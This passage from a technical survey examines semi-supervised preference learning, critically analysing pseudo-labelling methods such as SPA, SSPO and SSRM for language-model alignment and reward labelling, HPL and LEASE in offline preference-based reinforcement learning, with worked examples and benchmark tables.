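where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the logits of the trained and reference policies. If the whole response is one action, this multiplies every implicit margin by $1+\lambda$ and leaves the order of the pairs unchanged, so SPA would flag the same pairs without it. Token by token, the normalising constants can change the order. Even then the check is not independent, because it uses only the two policies already in training.

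### Sorting single responses by a threshold

Developers often have large collections of prompts with one answer each, gathered for supervised training. SSPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy:

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{|a|}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens. The method sorts each single response $a_j$ to a prompt $s_j$ by a threshold $\hat\delta$, with $z_j=1$ if $r_j=r_\theta(s_j,a_j)$ exceeds $\hat\delta$ and $z_j=0$ otherwise. With $n$ comparisons and $N$ single responses, the objective is

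$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L=\;&-\frac{\gamma_t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(s_i,a_i)-r_\theta(s_i,a_i')-\Delta\big)\\&-\frac{1-\gamma_t}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N\big[p\,z_j\log\sigma(r_j-\hat\delta)+(1-p)(1-z_j)\log\sigma(\hat\delta-r_j)\big].\end{aligned}$$

Here $\Delta$ is a margin that preferred responses should exceed, and $p$ is the assumed share of single responses that are good. The weight $\gamma_t=\max\{n/(n+N),\,e^{-\lambda t}\}$ starts near 1 and falls during training. With 611 comparisons and 20,786 single responses, it can fall to 0.03, so the pseudo-labels eventually get most of the weight. Lee and colleagues set $\hat\delta$ by estimating the score distributions of preferred and rejected responses in the comparisons and choosing the threshold that would misclassify the fewest responses.

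Their theorem assumes that both score distributions are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Let $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$ be the mean scores of preferred and rejected responses, and $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_l$ the corresponding scale parameters. If

$$n\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2}+e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right)\le\alpha,$$

then a threshold $\delta^*=\mu_l+t_1=\mu_w-t_2$ separates all the labelled preferred responses from all the rejected ones with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The two expressions for $\delta^*$ can agree only if the means are $t_1+t_2$ apart. For 611 comparisons, equal scales and $\alpha=0.05$, that is about nine times $\sigma_w$. Lee and colleagues accordingly describe the theorem as a conceptual foundation that applies once the model has learned a large enough margin. It covers only the labelled responses.

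A more basic problem is that the same threshold applies to every prompt. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score −0.2 and −0.4 on one prompt, and −1.0 and −1.3 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Comparisons within a prompt don't show whether the first prompt's rejected response is better than the second's preferred one. Average log-probability is also higher for predictable text, whether or not people like it.

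The experiments took the comparisons from UltraFeedback and the single responses from UltraChat. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

| Method | Mistral-7B, 611 comparisons | Mistral-7B, 6,113 | Llama-3-8B, 611 | Llama-3-8B, 6,113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| SSRM | 14.9 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
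| SPA | 18.2 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |

On Mistral, SSPO trained on 611 comparisons beat every other method trained on ten times as many. On Llama with 611 comparisons, it had no advantage over SSRM. Lee and colleagues also trained on medical and business data but evaluated those policies on the same general benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the medical answers improved.

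### Where the gain comes from

A pseudo-label adds no human judgement, and in the simplest case it has no effect on training. If a preference model gives a pair the margin $m$ and then trains on its own probability $\sigma(m)$ as a soft label, the derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-\sigma(m)=0$. A hard label for the favoured response does change the model, but only by enlarging the margin, so self-training would never change a ranking if every pair had separate parameters.

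With shared parameters, the unlabelled data can contribute structure, such as which features occur together. Suppose the margin is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ for two features of a pair, and that the second feature never varies in the English comparisons, which give $w_1=2$ and $w_2=0$. A Portuguese pair with features $(1,1)$ gets a confidence of 88% and passes an 80% filter. Training on it raises $w_2$, say to 1, which raises the confidence for another Portuguese pair, with features $(0,1)$, from 50% to 73%.

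Learning the second feature from pseudo-labels helps if people also like that feature. If the feature is just length, the model learns to prefer long answers in Portuguese, although nobody expressed that preference. This can happen even if every pseudo-label is correct.

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained PairRM, a ready-made reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, only on its own labels for a new dataset. Its accuracy on safety rose from 39.8% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. He and colleagues suggest that PairRM's original training lacked safety data. The new pairs contained no labels about safe behaviour, so they may have helped PairRM apply preferences it already had.

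Extra training on the human comparisons could explain part of SSRM's success. Each round trains on them again, and the experiments have no control that repeats them without pseudo-labels. Gemma-2B was only 52% accurate after training on 175,000 human comparisons, and He and colleagues found it under-confident, which suggests that more training on the same comparisons could have improved it.

SPA also weakens the original regularisation by changing the reference each round. Each round starts with an implicit margin of zero relative to the new reference, and DPO pushes the policy further in the direction it already favours. The policy can therefore move further from the original model than the first round's $\beta$ allowed. Ordinary DPO on the same 2,000 comparisons with a smaller $\beta$ would be a useful control. Kim and colleagues also report that SPA improves some models without any initial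 human comparisons, and that improvement cannot come from spreading human labels.

SSPO also gets information from the single responses themselves, because a person or a model wrote them. Raising the score of a response with $z_j=1$ amounts to weighted supervised training on it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user asks how to sew on a button, and the SSPO policy answers with a list of materials and numbered steps, much like an UltraChat response on the same subject.

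Results for different values of the assumed share $p$ suggest that accurate sorting explains only part of SSPO's gain. With Mistral and 6,113 comparisons, SSPO's win rate was 30.0% at $p=0.5$, 25.7% at $p=0.9$ and 25.6% at $p=0.1$. The two extreme values give opposite emphasis to good and bad responses, yet both beat SPA's 19.1%. Training settings may account for some of the rest, since SSPO's learning rate on Mistral was 20 times that of SimPO, whose loss SSPO applies to the comparisons.

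A small experiment on GPT-2 raises the same doubt. Each prompt was a list of ten random words, and the shortest word was preferred to the longest. When Lee and colleagues swapped half of the labels, SSPO was still 75.7% accurate with 10 pairs and 56.3% accurate with 100, which they take as evidence of robustness to noise. But the swapping left the labels with no information on average about which word to prefer, so the accuracy above 50% probably came from elsewhere, such as GPT-2's existing tendencies or the choice of settings using validation data.

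### How an early error grows

In the earlier example with actions A and B, the log-odds of A are $\theta\cdot d(s)$, and training on comparisons at $d=1$ that favour A gives $\theta=2$ when $\beta=1$. Suppose people also prefer A in two unlabelled states, with $d=0.5$ and $d=-1$.

| Unlabelled state | First pseudo-label | Confidence at $\theta=2$ | Confidence at $\theta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=0.5$ | A (correct) | 73% | 82% |
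| $d=-1$ | B (wrong) | 88% | 95% |

An 80% confidence filter keeps the wrong label in the first round and rejects the correct one. Training on the wrong label raises $\theta$, so the model makes the same mistake with more confidence in the next round. Including the human comparisons in every round doesn't help, because they also raise $\theta$. The filter selects labels by confidence, and an extrapolating model can be most confident where it is furthest from its data.

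SPA can also introduce errors where the policy has no preference. If the policy's implicit margin on a new pair is exactly zero, SPA still labels one response as the winner, and the next round of DPO trains the policy to prefer that arbitrary choice. Each round uses new prompts, but the preference carries over to similar ones because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them.

All three methods include some protection against labelling errors. He et al. list the spread of errors from a weak initial model as a limitation and rely on the confidence filter to reduce it. SPA smooths doubtful labels, and SSPO gives the human comparisons most of the weight early in training. These measures help when the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy on the new prompts, and checking this requires human labels on some of those prompts.

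### Reward labelling in control tasks

In a control task, the state is a physical configuration, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and the action is a command to its motors. People compare *segments*, which are short stretches of a recorded trajectory. The usual model applies Bradley–Terry to the summed rewards of each segment. A dataset may have 100 labelled pairs of segments and a million recorded steps without labels.

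In the standard method, developers fit a reward model to the labelled segments, use it to score every step of the unlabelled trajectories (*reward labelling*), and train a policy on the scored recordings with *offline reinforcement learning*, which never acts in the environment. The method resembles RMB-PO+, except that the policy has to learn from recorded actions instead of trying new ones. Unlike an unlabelled prompt, an unlabelled trajectory also shows what happened after each action.

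Reward labelling has a problem that does not arise in the bandit setting. If two segments have 100 steps each, subtracting 1 from every step's reward lowers both totals by 100 and changes no comparison. But if an episode ends when a walking robot falls, and the reward at every step is negative, the robot can raise its total by falling early. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance was much worse on some locomotion tasks unless they forced the learned rewards to be non-negative.

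### Using recordings to average over outcomes

Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL) uses unlabelled trajectories to correct the reward. Gao and colleagues illustrate the error it corrects with an example in which a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. Their four comparisons contain three risky segments that ended well and two that ended badly. An ordinary reward model trained on them can assign the risky action itself some of the credit for the good endings.

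HPL first learns a reward that depends on what happened next, $\hat r(s,a,z)$, where $z$ is a compressed description of the next few steps. It then averages over the outcomes that usually follow that action in the unlabelled recordings:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\mathbb E_{z\sim f(\cdot\mid s,a)}[\hat r(s,a,z)].$$

A neural network trained on the unlabelled trajectories supplies $f$. If the conditional reward is 1 for a good ending and −1 for a bad one, averaging over the labelled segments gives the risky action a reward of $0.6-0.4=0.2$, which is higher than the safe action's zero. Averaging over the unlabelled trajectories instead gives the risky action $0.1-0.9=-0.8$. The ordinary reward model overestimated the risky action in almost half of 500 trials on this problem, although it predicted every preference label correctly. HPL consistently scored the safe action higher.

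The main test used D4RL, a public collection of recordings of simulated robots, with 100 or 500 human comparisons for each locomotion dataset. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert.

| Task and recordings | Imitating preferred segments | Ordinary learned reward | Inverse preference learning | HPL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 22.2 | 64.3 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 97.4 |
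| Hopper, medium-expert | 5.2 | 86.3 | 67.8 | 104.0 | 107.4 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 9.0 | 69.5 | 42.3 | 64.1 | 82.2 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 0.4 | 90.8 | 106.1 | 108.9 | 111.7 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 36.4 | 14.1 | 11.5 | 70.9 | 78.5 |

On locomotion, imitating the preferred segments did far worse than reward labelling, which had the unlabelled trajectories as well. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so the gap cannot be attributed to the trajectories alone. HPL beat the ordinary reward method in four of the five rows, with the same trajectories available to both. Scores depend heavily on implementation. On the first Hopper dataset, the ordinary reward method scored 64.3 in Gao and colleagues' version but only 11.6 in earlier published work.

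### Control methods without a reward model

Several methods train a policy from compared segments without fitting a separate reward model. *Contrastive preference learning*, the closest of these to DPO, makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely relative to those in the rejected one. Its preference loss uses only labelled segments, not unlabelled trajectories.

*Offline preference-guided policy optimisation* (OPPO) uses unlabelled trajectories without learning a reward model. It learns a compact code for each recorded trajectory and a policy that reproduces the trajectory from its code. Neither step needs preference labels. It then uses the preference comparisons to search for a code that corresponds to behaviour people prefer.

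Gao and colleagues' benchmark includes neither method. The table does include inverse preference learning, which also avoids a separate reward model by deriving the reward from the policy's value estimates. It did worse than the ordinary learned reward in four of the five rows, but that is little evidence about the other two methods, which work differently.

### Filtering pairs that a model generated

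In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) apply pseudo-labels to control. They train a model of the environment on the unlabelled recordings and run the current policy in it to produce new pairs of segments. Three reward models then label each pair. The method keeps a pair only if the reward models' average confidence is above 85% or 95%, depending on the task, and their predictions differ little.

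The bound in Liu and colleagues' paper shows the cost of wrong labels. With $N_l$ human labels and $N_u$ pseudo-labels, the reward model's expected loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\widehat{\mathcal L}+\eta\,\Omega+4\widehat{\mathfrak R}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}.$$

Here $\widehat{\mathcal L}$ is the training loss, $\eta$ bounds the share of wrong pseudo-labels, $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\widehat{\mathfrak R}$ measures how flexible the reward model is. Generating more pairs shrinks the last term but not $\eta\,\Omega$. A stricter filter should lower $\eta$, but each wrong label that passes then distorts the loss more. Replacing the true label with a wrong one changes a pair's loss by 1.7 at 85% confidence and by 2.9 at 95%.

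The experiments used 100 labelled pairs and compared the results with published scores for 2,000 pairs. CQL and IQL are offline reinforcement learning algorithms. Each figure is an average over six D4RL datasets.

| Tasks and algorithm | 2,000 labelled pairs | 100 labelled pairs | 100, plus filtered pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| locomotion, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| locomotion, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
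| hand manipulation, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| hand manipulation, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

The pseudo-labels helped on average in every row, though the gain on locomotion with IQL was small. Most of the five-point gain in the first row comes from one dataset, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18 across three seeds.

Unfiltered pseudo-labels could make results worse. With them, the reward model's predictions collapsed into a narrow range and were less accurate than those of a model trained on the 100 human labels alone. On one locomotion dataset (HalfCheetah, medium-expert) with IQL, the policy scored 59.1 without pseudo-labels, 54.5 with unfiltered ones and 60.2 with filtered ones. On both Hopper datasets, the filtered score was slightly below the score without pseudo-labels, so filtering offset most of the harm there but produced no gain.

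The benchmark may also be too easy to reveal self-reinforcing errors. LEASE with CQL averaged 63.6 on locomotion with only 20 labelled pairs, compared with 64.4 with 100. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the D4RL rewards, which a model can learn fairly accurately from a few comparisons.
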